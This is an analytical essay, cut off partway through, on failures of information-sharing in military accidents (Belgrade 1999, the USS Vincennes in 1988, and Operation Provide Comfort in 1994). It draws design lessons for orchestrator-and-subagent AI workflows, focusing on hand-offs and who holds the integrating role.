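# Military accidents under distributed command, and what they predict for teams of AI agents

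## Divided roles, divided information and three questions to ask of each accident

In distributed command, several people, units or machines each hold part of the knowledge, authority and means of action needed for a single decision. Modern armed forces, disaster agencies and police forces work this way, usually with good results. When it fails, investigators sometimes find that somebody inside the organisation already had the fact that would have prevented the deaths. Four military accidents have raised this possibility: the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988, the loss of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, the attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and the strikes on a school in Minab in 2026. Software companies now build teams of AI agents in a similar way, with one agent dividing a task among others, so these accidents may offer some warning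 about such teams.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's Kosovo campaign, illustrates the problem. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it housed a Yugoslav arms agency. A CIA analyst who had no part in choosing the target but knew about the arms agency's headquarters looked at maps and satellite photographs and thought something was wrong. On 4 May, the New York Times reported, he telephoned a mid-level officer at a NATO command in Naples with his doubts. He did not know that the building was an embassy. By a Pentagon spokesman's account, he told the military only that they might not have picked the best target. The strike went ahead three days later. Up-to-date maps turned up at the CIA afterwards, but CIA director George Tenet testified, according to The Independent, that the military planners had not consulted them. In *CIA Director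 Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, Tenet (1999) also conceded that the CIA had no institutional process for applying all its resources to the choice of target.

### Why armed forces divide the work

Speed, specialisation and distance all lead armed forces to divide roles and information. A pilot who must ask a remote headquarters about every turn will lose to one who doesn't have to. Nobody masters radar, intelligence analysis, weapons and the law of war at once. If one headquarters takes every decision, an enemy can stop the whole force by destroying that headquarters or jamming its radios.

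The U.S. Air Force's doctrine manual *Command and Control* (2025) divides authority among three layers. One commander keeps overall responsibility, subordinate commanders receive the authority to plan and run their own operations, and the units below them may adapt their tasks to the commander's intent. The manual warns that subordinates with too little authority may exceed it, and that giving them too much may produce chaotic, uncoordinated operations. In January 2025 the Air Force still preferred central control in practice and delegated when conditions called for it. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) argues for delegating more, provided that information is tightly shared. It says that successful air campaigns such as the Battle of Britain combined such sharing with decisions at the point of action.

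That condition is hard to meet, because authority and information do not travel together. A commander can delegate authority with one order. Sharing information takes radios that work with each other, and it takes somebody who notices that a fact matters to a person in another unit. Alberts and Vassiliou (2015), in *The Quest for Key Information*, therefore describe any command arrangement by three separate variables: who may decide, who interacts with whom, and who receives which information. Action can come apart from all of these. Two of their examples show how:

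- After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US disaster agency FEMA had a nearly complete plan for evacuating people from the New Orleans Superdome. The general in command of the military task force told the National Guard to cancel the plan and did not inform FEMA. The evacuation lost at least a day. Here one body held the authority and another was about to act.
- During the invasion of Grenada in 1983, US Marines in the north and Army Rangers in the south could not talk to each other by radio. When the Marines ran into trouble, the Rangers learned of it too late to help. They had the means to act and lacked the information.

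Dividing roles and information does little harm when each fact goes straight to someone who needs it. Alberts and Vassiliou tested this with ELICIT, an environment in which experimenters give small facts to members of an organisation that has to solve a problem. Some facts are essential, some are supporting and some are noise. In one version, every unit directly receives all the essential facts for its part of the problem, so a traditional hierarchy needs no sharing between units. In the other, more than half of the facts start in the wrong place and have to cross the organisation. More networked structures shared more across units and could succeed at more complex missions, but better sharing rules could not make up for a structure unsuited to the task. These runs used software agents instead of people, so they are better evidence about structure than about how tired people handle unusual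 reports.

Facts move through an organisation by hand-offs. A hand-off is the passing of information or a task from one role to the next, including any details that are lost and any guesses that come to be treated as fact on the way. If the first report says "possible" and the second leaves the word out, a third person reading the second report may take as certain something nobody established.

### The three questions

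After an accident of this kind, people often conclude that no one was assessing the whole situation. That can mean several different failures, which three questions distinguish.

1. Were the decisive facts inside the organisation?
2. Was someone charged with joining them?
3. Did that person have the means and the time to stop the action?

The first question is whether the organisation as a whole had the decisive fact. If nobody had it, a better arrangement of roles would have changed nothing, and the remedy is better sensors or more intelligence work. The answer depends on where the investigator draws the organisation's boundary. During Katrina the mayor of New Orleans declared the city's convention centre a refuge, and FEMA did not learn of this for two days, by which time about 19,000 people were stranded there without supplies. An investigator who treats the relief effort as one organisation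 will answer yes, while one who looks at FEMA alone will answer no. The form in which the organisation had the fact also matters, because a person who knows something can speak up, whereas somebody has to find and read a map left in a drawer.

If the facts were available, the next question is whose job it was to compare them. Someone in an integrating role has the duty to put separate reports together and the power to stop the action if they do not fit. Sometimes no such role exists, which is roughly what Tenet conceded about the CIA's choice of target. In other cases more than one person could claim the role; Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, stress overlaps and boundary areas, where it is unclear which of two controllers is responsible. The people on shift may then disagree about who has the duty, even if the organisation chart assigns it clearly.

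A duty is of little use to someone who lacks the means and time to carry it out. The means include authority over whoever is about to act and a working channel to reach them. The Belgrade analyst had enough time, three days, but he had no part in selecting the target and could only voice a doubt. In Oslo on 22 July 2011, time was short. After the bombing there, a citizen gave the police a description of the likely perpetrator and his vehicle's licence number. The officers did not pass these up the chain for at least twenty minutes, and the right people received them after two hours, when the shootings on the island of Utøya had already begun.

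If all three answers are yes, the facts were within reach, and an officer who had the duty to put them together could have stopped the attack but did not. "No one was assessing the whole" then describes that officer's conduct, and it can serve as an excuse. Theories of practical drift (units slowly departing from written procedures) and diffusion of responsibility (people doing less when others could also act) are meant to explain such conduct. Creating a post is the remedy when none existed, but adding a second supervisor beside one who did not act may only give each of them a reason to leave the matter to the other.

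### Identification, permission and radar control

Three pieces of military machinery recur in the accidents. The first is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which an interrogator on a ship or aircraft sends a coded query and a transponder on another aircraft returns a coded reply. The types of reply are called modes. Some are only for military use, and civil airliners reply in others. A correct military reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly crew may have set the wrong code, the transponder may have failed, or a mountain may have blocked the signal.

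Rules of engagement are orders that specify when and against whom a force may use weapons. They can also require whoever operates a weapon to get someone else's permission to fire. Leveson and colleagues report that the commander of the no-fly zone over northern Iraq made its rules conservative because forces of several nations took part. The rules were meant to slow down any confrontation. Such a delay gives whoever holds an integrating role time to work.

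AWACS, short for Airborne Warning and Control System, is a US radar aircraft whose crew tracks and directs other aircraft. In the Iraqi operation, the crew divided this work. One controller handled traffic on the way to the zone, another handled traffic inside it, surveillance staff identified unknown aircraft, and a separate officer on board had to make sure pilots followed the rules of engagement. An AWACS seems well suited to an integrating role because its radar covers far more sky than a fighter's, but directing aircraft is different from commanding them. US Air Force doctrine reserves the word "control" for a commander's authority and classes an AWACS crew's work as battle management.

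### How an agent workflow is built

A language model on its own only produces text. In *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, Anthropic defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a search or a change to a file, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then takes its next step. An agent's context is the text available to it when it acts. Its only information about the case at hand is what is already in the context or what it adds by using a tool.

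A model's context is limited, and the model recalls what is in it less accurately as the context grows. This gives engineers a reason similar to the military's for dividing work. In an agent workflow, several model instances share a task, call tools and pass results to one another. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting, for most purposes, with an orchestrator and subagents. The orchestrator divides the task, gives each subagent one part and assembles the results.

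OpenAI gives a small example in its developer documentation. A software company wants one summary of two product releases. Release A lets customers filter searches by date, and their existing queries will continue to work. Release B changes the export function to return a download link instead of the file, so customers must update their programs. The orchestrator gives each release's notes to a separate subagent, tells it to use only those notes, and combines the two answers. Suppose the first subagent reports that customers don't need to change anything. This is true of release A but not of the two releases together, and the subagent can't tell that from its context. The orchestrator has both answers, but if it puts the first one at the top of the summary, customers' exports will break even though both subagents did their work correctly.

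An orchestrator can hardly miss the conflict between two short texts, but hand-offs are harder in larger tasks. A subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of one or two thousand. Anthropic describes a code review in which one subagent looks for security flaws and another assesses the program's architecture. If the first finds a login flaw that is relevant to the second's analysis, the orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on. Critical details are often lost after several such hand-offs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add that subagents generally cannot see the full task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, all of them are affected. They conclude that testing each agent separately cannot establish that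 the system is safe.

Software can also divide authority, information and action among different agents. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual for its programming tool Claude Code, describes subagents that each have their own context, tools and permissions. A designer can let one subagent read files but not change them. Two of the built-in subagents, which search and plan, start without the project's file of standing instructions to make them faster and cheaper. Unlike the Marines and Rangers on Grenada, though, agents often share a store of information. In OpenAI's system, when a developer attaches a working environment, the orchestrator and all subagents share its files, so an agent that lacks a fact in its context may be able to find it with a single search.

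Designers also have to decide which agent is responsible for the result. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* treats this as the first design choice, and uses "handoff" only when control of the conversation moves to a specialist agent. The alternative is a manager agent that calls on specialists and keeps responsibility for the final answer. Some workflows add a verifier, an agent that accepts or rejects another's output. Anthropic warns that a verifier told to check whether the output is good, without further criteria, will approve whatever it receives, so adding one may not fill the integrating role. For any workflow, the three questions become whether some agent had the fact or could have fetched it, whether any agent had instructions to compare the results, and whether that agent could block a tool call before the software carried it out.

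### Accident reports as evidence

Developers can answer such questions partly from logs. OpenAI's system records which agent ran a given command, although the record may omit the text of messages between agents. For a military accident, the main source is usually a report by a board of officers, often from the service involved, based on interviews, recordings and documents. The public version commonly omits names and classified passages, which may include those showing what an intelligence office knew.

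Witnesses have reasons to shape what they tell a board. Leveson and colleagues found that the fighter pilots in the 1994 accident gave one explanation immediately afterwards and a different one a week later, when they faced possible charges of negligent homicide. In two years of inquiries into that accident, investigators counted more than 130 mistakes and found no single cause, and later authors working from much the same record gave significantly different explanations. Hindsight also distorts a board's view, because the board knows which fact was decisive and can trace it backwards, while the people on duty had that fact among many others that turned out not to matter.

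These weaknesses affect some of the three questions more than others. Records such as database entries or logged calls often show whether a fact was inside the organisation. Written orders show who was responsible for putting the facts together, though daily practice may have moved away from them. Unless a recording survives, the reports are weakest on whether that person could still have stopped the attack, because the answer depends on a timeline of minutes or seconds and on what people remember having understood.

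## 1988: the USS Vincennes shoots down Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an aircraft that its crew took for an attacking Iranian fighter. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its regular route from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. The ship's radar had tracked the airliner correctly from the runway to impact. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and missile system that tracks hundreds of ships and aircraft at once and records its data on tape. Investigators could therefore compare the recorded data, second by second, with what the people in the control room remembered seeing and saying.

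Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) consists of his findings and the comments of the officers above him. Writers have argued over it ever since.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war and were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy had been escorting tankers since 1987. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and American commanders afterwards received clearer orders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. US and Iranian forces fought a naval battle in April 1988. In late June, Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the American holiday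 weekend of 4 July.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were questioning merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. The Vincennes's helicopter went to watch the gunboats, and at 0615Z (Greenwich time; mid-morning in the Gulf) its crew reported that one group had fired at it. The captain, Will Rogers, took his ship north at high speed with the frigate Elmer Montgomery. At 0643Z both ships opened fire on the boats, and they were still firing when the airliner took off four minutes later. At 0650Z a round jammed in the Vincennes's forward gun. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

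### Who did what in the control room

A warship's crew fights from its combat information centre, a dark room full of display consoles. Six people there matter most to this case:

- Captain Rogers commanded the ship. Only he and the tactical action officer could release weapons. He let subordinates act unless he objected, and he relied on spoken reports because his operators, he said, were better trained than he was to read the numerical displays.
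- The tactical action officer directed the gun battle and the ship's course and speed.
- "GW", short for the call sign Golf Whiskey, was in charge of air defence for the American ships in the area. He sat at the captain's left, judged whether an aircraft was a threat and recommended what to do.
- The anti-air warfare coordinator handled air defence for the Vincennes itself.
- The identification supervisor queried aircraft with the IFF equipment and put a name to them.
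- The tactical information coordinator passed details of aircraft to other ships and to the officers at the front of the room.

Rogers had changed this division of duties on the way to the Gulf. Under the ship's standing doctrine, the anti-air warfare coordinator put the air picture together. Rogers moved that work to GW and assigned his best air-defence officer, who had served aboard for five years, to that position. The new coordinator was an inexperienced officer who had learned the job only by doing it. Fogarty concluded that the change left the coordinator acting largely as a console operator, and he was slow at the console. In the last two minutes the missile operator requested a guidance radar 23 times, and the system rejected each request because the coordinator had not completed the authorisation. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the change had removed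 a second check on what the ship's air-defence operators reported.

GW was responsible for integrating the air picture, but he was also the ship's talker on the radio net to Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force from a ship in Bahrain. GW had to describe both the gun battle and the air picture to Less's staff while he was assessing an unknown aircraft. According to Fogarty, combining these duties made him less able to judge for himself what the aircraft was and how it was flying.

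The room's overloaded internal voice circuit made things worse. Net 15 was meant for the captain and a few senior coordinators, but operators at many other stations had connected to it, which weakened the signal and forced everyone to switch back and forth between nets 15 and 16. Witnesses said it was hard to get information across, and operators didn't always say whom they were calling. The four large screens at the front could not make up for this, because they showed each aircraft's position, course and label but not its altitude. To learn that, an officer had to select the aircraft and read a number on a small display at his own console.

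### From take-off to impact

The table sets the recorded data beside what people in the room reported. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (Z) | Ship's recorded data | Reports and actions in the room |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles, 900 feet, civilian code 6760 | "Unknown, assumed enemy", the standing label for any aircraft coming out of Iran |
| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
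| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | Military code 1100, possible F-14; GW tells headquarters an Iranian F-14 is inbound |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | GW announces that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 0652 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Rogers holds fire |
| 0653 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | From about 0653:45, reports that the aircraft is descending |
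| 0654:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 0654:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. At 0651Z Less agreed to the plan but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held fire because his crew had not detected the radar signals that a fighter preparing to attack might emit. He could not wait much longer, since Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles and his own defences became less effective inside 10.

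The warnings included the correct altitudes. The crew member on the military distress frequency gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 0649Z, 7,000 at 0651Z and 9,000 at 0652Z. A colleague on the civilian distress frequency then gave it as 10,000. Anyone who compared these broadcasts would have known that the aircraft was climbing.

The pilot never answered, and Rogers counted this against him, although Less's headquarters had told arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not respond on the military frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency either, because he was busy climbing and talking to two air traffic control centres. The ship couldn't easily call him on the centres' frequencies because its one suitable radio was tuned to the distress frequency, and changing the preset could take an hour.

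### A code from the airfield and a label that lost its "possible"

The identification supervisor had two sources of IFF replies. The main Aegis computer matched each reply to a particular aircraft, and for Flight 655 it only ever held civilian code 6760 in Mode III. A separate control box showed only replies from the area of sky or ground inside its range gate, which is a window of distance. When an operator selected a moving aircraft, the gate stayed where it was until he reset it by hand.

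The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas but did not move the range gate for almost 90 seconds, so the identification equipment remained set to receive replies from the airfield as the airliner flew toward the ship. A reply from an aircraft on the ground would not normally have carried 47 miles, but that day a layer of air near the sea was trapping radio signals and carrying them much further. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas had probably answered in Mode II with code 1100, which the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor attributed this reply to the aircraft he had selected.

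According to the minute-by-minute reconstruction in the U.S. Department of Defense report, he announced the code and a "possible" F-14 to all stations. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. This check was correct and so was its result, but he still reported the aircraft to other ships as an F-14. Another operator typed "F-14" beside its symbol on the large screen, and GW told headquarters that an Iranian F-14 was inbound. All of this happened within about a minute, and the word "possible" was lost somewhere in these hand-offs.

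Several people were also ready to believe the F-14 identification because they thought they had already heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report F-14s taking off. The operator there denied saying so. Fogarty judged that someone in that room had probably given the first alert, but added that the crew's belief had the same effect either way, because they seemed to have two independent identifications.

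One officer, Lieutenant William Montford, questioned the label. At about 0651Z he jumped up from behind Rogers and called out that the aircraft was possibly commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Nobody told Montford to check, and no one else pursued the question.

### The altitude reports

The tactical information coordinator feared that the gun battle would distract the officers in front of him. He told the inquiry that he used every gap on net 15 to update them on the approaching aircraft, and near the end he was shouting. The figures that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. After that, the coordinator reported that its altitude was falling, and he remembered repeating this at each mile from 11 miles in. Rogers turned the key 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report.

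Nobody has fully explained the mistake. Crist observed that the coordinator could not have been reading his own display, where the altitude figure was rising. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or that he may have mixed up the two figures on his display. The equipment made either mistake easier because it showed altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling.

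Fogarty also thought stress played a part. After consulting Navy medical specialists, he suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which the specialists called "scenario fulfilment". The coordinator also thought the anti-air warfare coordinator was weak, which seems to have led him to take charge himself.

Others in the room also remembered the aircraft descending. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, considers this a serious problem for the stress explanation. She cites Rogers's memoir, which quotes a Navy medical team that spent three days with him and the crew. The team thought it highly implausible that five or more experienced people, each looking at his own display, would all make the same perceptual error.

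That would be a strong argument if the five had reached their conclusions separately. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had, and some of the witnesses' evidence supports him. Several of them gave the aircraft's civilian code as 6675, a number that appears nowhere in the computer's data on the flight. The ship's first full report after the shooting contained the same wrong code and put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. People who make the same mistake about an arbitrary number probably got it from one another. If they had also heard over net 15 that the aircraft was descending, the room had a common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several checks because they all depend on the same thing.

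GW could have settled the matter, but he said he accepted the reports because they came from people he knew to be reliable. Crist said bluntly that the display directly in front of GW would have shown the altitude rising, and that he made no attempt to look. The first two of the three questions therefore have clear answers. The decisive facts were available aboard the Vincennes, and GW had the duty to put them together. He also had the means, since a glance takes a second or two, but he had less than half a minute to think of doing it.

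### Two aircraft, one track number

Rogers came to prefer another explanation, which involved the track numbers given to aircraft. American ships in the Gulf shared radar information over a data link, and each gave new aircraft a four-digit track number from its own block. If two ships reported the same aircraft, the Aegis computer merged the reports under one number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131. At 0648Z the computer on the Vincennes merged the two tracks under 4131 and released 4474, without alerting the operators.

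*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that drew on interviews with Rogers, describes what Rogers believed happened next. A destroyer outside the Gulf gave the free number, 4474, to an American A-6 attack aircraft more than 100 miles away, and the British ship HMS Manchester passed it on over the link. When the airliner was about 20 miles off, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed the number into a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, so he read out the figures for the A-6, which was flying fast and descending.

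The data in the U.S. Department of Defense report confirm part of this. At 0651Z the Manchester transmitted track number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. In the next minute an operator at a fire-control console on the Vincennes selected that number for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, a speed the airliner never reached. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this doesn't address the reuse of 4474.

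Dotterway found that altitude and distance in the recorded data had a correlation of −0.997 without the reading for 4474, but only −0.293 with it. This shows that the reading belonged to a different aircraft, which was already clear from its position, but not that anyone reported the A-6's altitude to Rogers. No recording can settle whether anyone did, because the ship did not tape its internal voice circuits and investigators couldn't recover what Rogers, GW and the tactical action officer had selected at their consoles.

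The timing also counts against the theory. The computer dropped 4474 about forty seconds after the operator looked at it, so by 0653:45 at the latest. Most of the tactical information coordinator's repeated reports of a descent came after that. A reused number could explain one false report at around 20 miles, but hardly his continual reports at the end. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, nevertheless presents the exchange about 4474 as established fact in *The Fog of War*.

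### What people elsewhere knew

On 28 June Less's headquarters had sent its ships a list of commercial flights for the first time. It showed Flight 655 leaving Bandar Abbas at 0620Z on Tuesdays and Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. On Less's flagship the schedules were in the operations office, and nobody had plotted them in the room where he and his staff were following events. The Vincennes also had the list, and its identification supervisor checked it when the aircraft first appeared but didn't find the flight. Cox thinks the dark room, the two time zones involved and the flight's 27-minute delay all contributed. Bringing the schedules into Less's control room would have helped only if someone there had read them more accurately than the supervisor did.

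The data-link receiver on Less's flagship was not working, so his staff depended on voice reports and he could not check what GW told him. His agreement to the plan to fire gave it a second authority's approval without adding another source of information.

According to Cox, Less also did not know that the Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters when he allowed it to fire on the boats. The rules of engagement permitted ships to enter those waters only in limited circumstances, such as pursuing an attacker that was still an imminent threat. At 0639Z Less had asked whether the boats were leaving, and the Vincennes replied that they were approaching. In a critical article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1993, Evans cites Crowe's later testimony to Congress that the boats turned toward the Vincennes only at 0642Z, a minute after Rogers had permission to fire.

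The most useful information was aboard the Sides, whose captain, Commander David Carlson, received the same track data as Rogers over the link. Carlson noted that the aircraft was climbing, was not very fast and was emitting no radar signals, and that F-14s had no record of attacking ships, and he decided it was no threat. He was astonished to hear that Rogers intended to shoot, but he reasoned that the cruiser had better equipment and an intelligence team. Carlson remembered thinking, "He must know something I don't know," and he did not transmit his doubts.

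Carlson still thought the aircraft might be an F-14. Cox says he recognised it as an airliner, but Carlson's own account to Evans does not go that far. An operator in his crew on the Sides read a civilian code in the 6700 series, took the aircraft for a regular pilgrim flight and, by a colleague's account, told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson learned of the identification only after the Vincennes had fired its missiles, so it had failed to pass both within the Sides and between the two ships. By then Rogers also had tactical control of the Sides, so Carlson would have been contradicting the officer directing him. He later accepted some of the blame for not pressing for another look.

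### Would better information have changed the decision?

In his August 1988 endorsement of the report, Crowe argued that none of the errors had been critical. Without the report of a military code, he wrote, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it just like an F-14. Crowe argued that a civilian code would not have ruled out an attack, because an attacker can send a civilian code or none at all, as Iranian F-4s had done in April. Air corridors cover more than half the Gulf, so an aircraft's presence in one proves little. The false altitude reports came in the last seconds, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have dived on the ship. Crowe considered three facts decisive, none of which anyone could have corrected in time: the aircraft had left a military airfield during a gun battle, it was flying straight at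 the ship, and it did not answer.

The standing orders gave him some support, since they described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to be behaving normally. So did American experience in the previous month, when US ships issued 150 challenges in the region, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

But those numbers also count against Rogers. Well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week. If ships had challenged only two of them in a month, their crews must have been recognising airliners by altitude, route and code, without waiting for a pilot to speak. Those signs still had some value on 3 July, although the gun battle gave Rogers reason to trust them less. He was still weighing evidence when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and he waited because it was not emitting radar signals.

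Crowe's subordinates did not fully agree with him either. Fogarty defended Rogers's decision as prudent, but wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. Crist thought that GW's last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe's method misses this possibility because he removes only one error at a time. Without any of the errors, Rogers would have seen an unresponsive aircraft coming toward him, but climbing along an airway and sending a civilian code. The rules of engagement required positive identification before he fired, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. Hostile intent would have been much harder to infer from that information.

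Carlson's judgement is the closest thing to a test. He had the false F-14 label but the true altitude, and he saw no threat. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was going to pass his ship rather than fly over it, and his ship was not in a gun battle. He told the investigators that people had enough information to prevent the shooting if they had processed it properly, and he complained that the investigators never addressed this.

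Evans also attacks Crowe's argument about the shortage of time. Fogarty and his superiors wrote at length about the pressure of the last five minutes but did not ask who had created it. Rogers had steamed toward the boats at top speed for half an hour. The helicopter he said he was protecting could fly away at three times the speed of his ship, and its pilot admitted under oath that he had gone closer to the boats than his orders allowed. Evans thinks a slower approach would have left more time to deal with both the boats and the aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, reported in December 1988 that the Vincennes had been well inside Iranian waters. Crowe conceded this to Congress in 1992 but argued that the ship had a right of innocent passage. Evans replied that the ship was not passing through. Rogers continued to deny that it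 had entered Iranian waters.

Evans's argument bears on the third question because earlier decisions partly determined how long the encounter lasted. Seven minutes is very little time to find an error that has spread among the crew. But the crew might not have used extra time well, since nobody followed up Montford's suggestion in the more than two minutes they had after he spoke up.

### What the Navy tried next

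Most of Fogarty's recommendations addressed the faults he had found. He asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens, to find a way of making the range gate follow the selected aircraft, and to look into the overloaded voice circuit. He wanted the Navy to strengthen the anti-air warfare coordinator's position and relieve GW of the radio. He also suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners and send the proper civilian codes, so that crews would practise holding fire. Crowe added that GW or the coordinator should confirm any important report that changed the picture just before the captain fired. This was sensible advice, even though Crowe thought such a report had probably made no difference in this case.

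Crist had also given an administrative censure to one officer, whose name the released text omits. Crowe objected that the officer's conduct was not culpable and that such a private letter could not stay private after so much publicity. According to the U.S. Department of Defense papers, the Secretary of Defense ordered Crist to withdraw the censure.

More effort went into research on people. Fogarty had recommended a study of stress among the crews of modern warships, and Crist wanted battle simulations to measure how overload affects participants. In October 1988 five psychologists testified to a House of Representatives committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. They said predictable failings of judgement under intense stress, compounded by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shooting, and asked for more money to study decisions in combat. Congress authorised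 a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS.

Roberts has doubts about how this programme began. Fogarty had written only that stress "may have played a major role", because he could not otherwise reconcile the tapes with the testimony. The psychologists based their evidence on his report and its endorsements, but they presented his guess as a finding, dropping the uncertainty just as an earlier hand-off had dropped the word "possible". Studies under the new programme then used the Vincennes to illustrate how stress affects decisions. Roberts would have preferred a mixed team of engineers, sociologists and systems analysts to look for causes before anyone settled on a remedy.

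Some of the errors could have happened without stress. A calm operator could also have left the range gate on the airfield, and the computer would have changed the airliner's track number without an alert even on a quiet day. Still, her criticism doesn't show that stress was unimportant, and training people to decide under pressure is worthwhile whatever happened on 3 July.

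## 1994: two F-15s shoot down two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots were under much less pressure than the crew of the Vincennes, who had seven minutes to judge one aircraft during a gun battle. Nobody was firing at the F-15s, and the helicopters were flying away from the people the pilots were there to protect. Both flights were in contact with the same AWACS radar aircraft. Its crew had talked to the helicopters that morning, and an officer on board had the authority to call the fighters off.

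A board of officers under Major General James Andrus investigated the shootdown for six weeks and heard 137 witnesses. A congressional committee later asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to check the board's work. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reprints Andrus's opinion and draws on interviews with over 160 people. GAO agreed with Andrus that a chain of errors, ending with the pilots' misidentification, had caused the shootdown. But it found that the board's report was wrong about who could have prevented the shootdown.

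### A helicopter unit outside the system

Operation Provide Comfort began in April 1991, after the Iraqi army had crushed a Kurdish revolt. American, Turkish, British and French aircraft enforced a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, and the coalition barred Iraqi troops from a smaller security zone inside it.

A combined task force at Incirlik air base in Turkey commanded the operation, and its air component ran the flying. The air component's director of operations published the rules for aircrews and supervised each day's flights through a mission director on the ground at Incirlik and an officer aboard the AWACS called the Airborne Command Element. The Army's Black Hawks worked for a different branch of the task force, the Military Coordination Center, which dealt with Kurdish leaders, relief agencies and the Iraqi military from the town of Zakhu, just inside Iraq. On paper, the air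 component also had tactical control of these helicopters, meaning the authority to direct their movements in detail.

In practice it left the helicopters alone. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, by the military lawyer Eflein, traces this to 1991, drawing on the board's report and later testimony. The operations plan of that July made a ground commander responsible for coordinating helicopter flights. In September most of the ground troops left and his headquarters closed, but nobody rewrote the plan or took over the work. By 1994 the director of operations did not think he was responsible for helicopters in the no-fly zone. A colonel on the task force staff didn't know that his post included coordinating them with the fighters.

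A mission crew commander was in charge aboard the AWACS. Under him, a senior director supervised the en-route controller and the zone controller. Surveillance staff worked separately under their own officer. The Airborne Command Element was also aboard but reported to the mission director on the ground.

This crew was working together for the first time. According to Leveson and colleagues, it had done only one of the two required simulator sessions, and in that session some members were missing and the list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks. Andrus found that the mission crew commander had flown once in three months and was not currently qualified. The zone controller, a second lieutenant, had finished his training in February and was on his first operational mission. Commanders had foreseen the problem of new crews and sent two experienced instructors along to explain local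 practice. One was taking a break in the galley, while the other read a book and napped.

### How the helicopters disappeared from the schedule

Every day the air component issued an Air Tasking Order, which listed the flights with their times, radio frequencies and identification codes. Army helicopter missions changed from day to day, so the order listed their times only as "as required", which at least indicated that helicopters might be flying. In the cockpit, pilots used a flow sheet, a short version of the order strapped to the knee. Whoever prepared the sheet left the helicopters out altogether, because an entry of "as required" was no use to a pilot.

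Better information existed at Incirlik. The Military Coordination Center sent its flight details to the task force's operations centre, but they arrived too late for the staff meetings. Eflein found that nobody passed them to the air component's schedulers, the mission director or the Airborne Command Element. Others had learned of the trip through personal contact. According to an account published by the Air Commando Association, a special-operations commander who had just spent some days flying with the Black Hawks knew that the Center's outgoing head was taking his successor around northern Iraq that day to meet Kurdish leaders.

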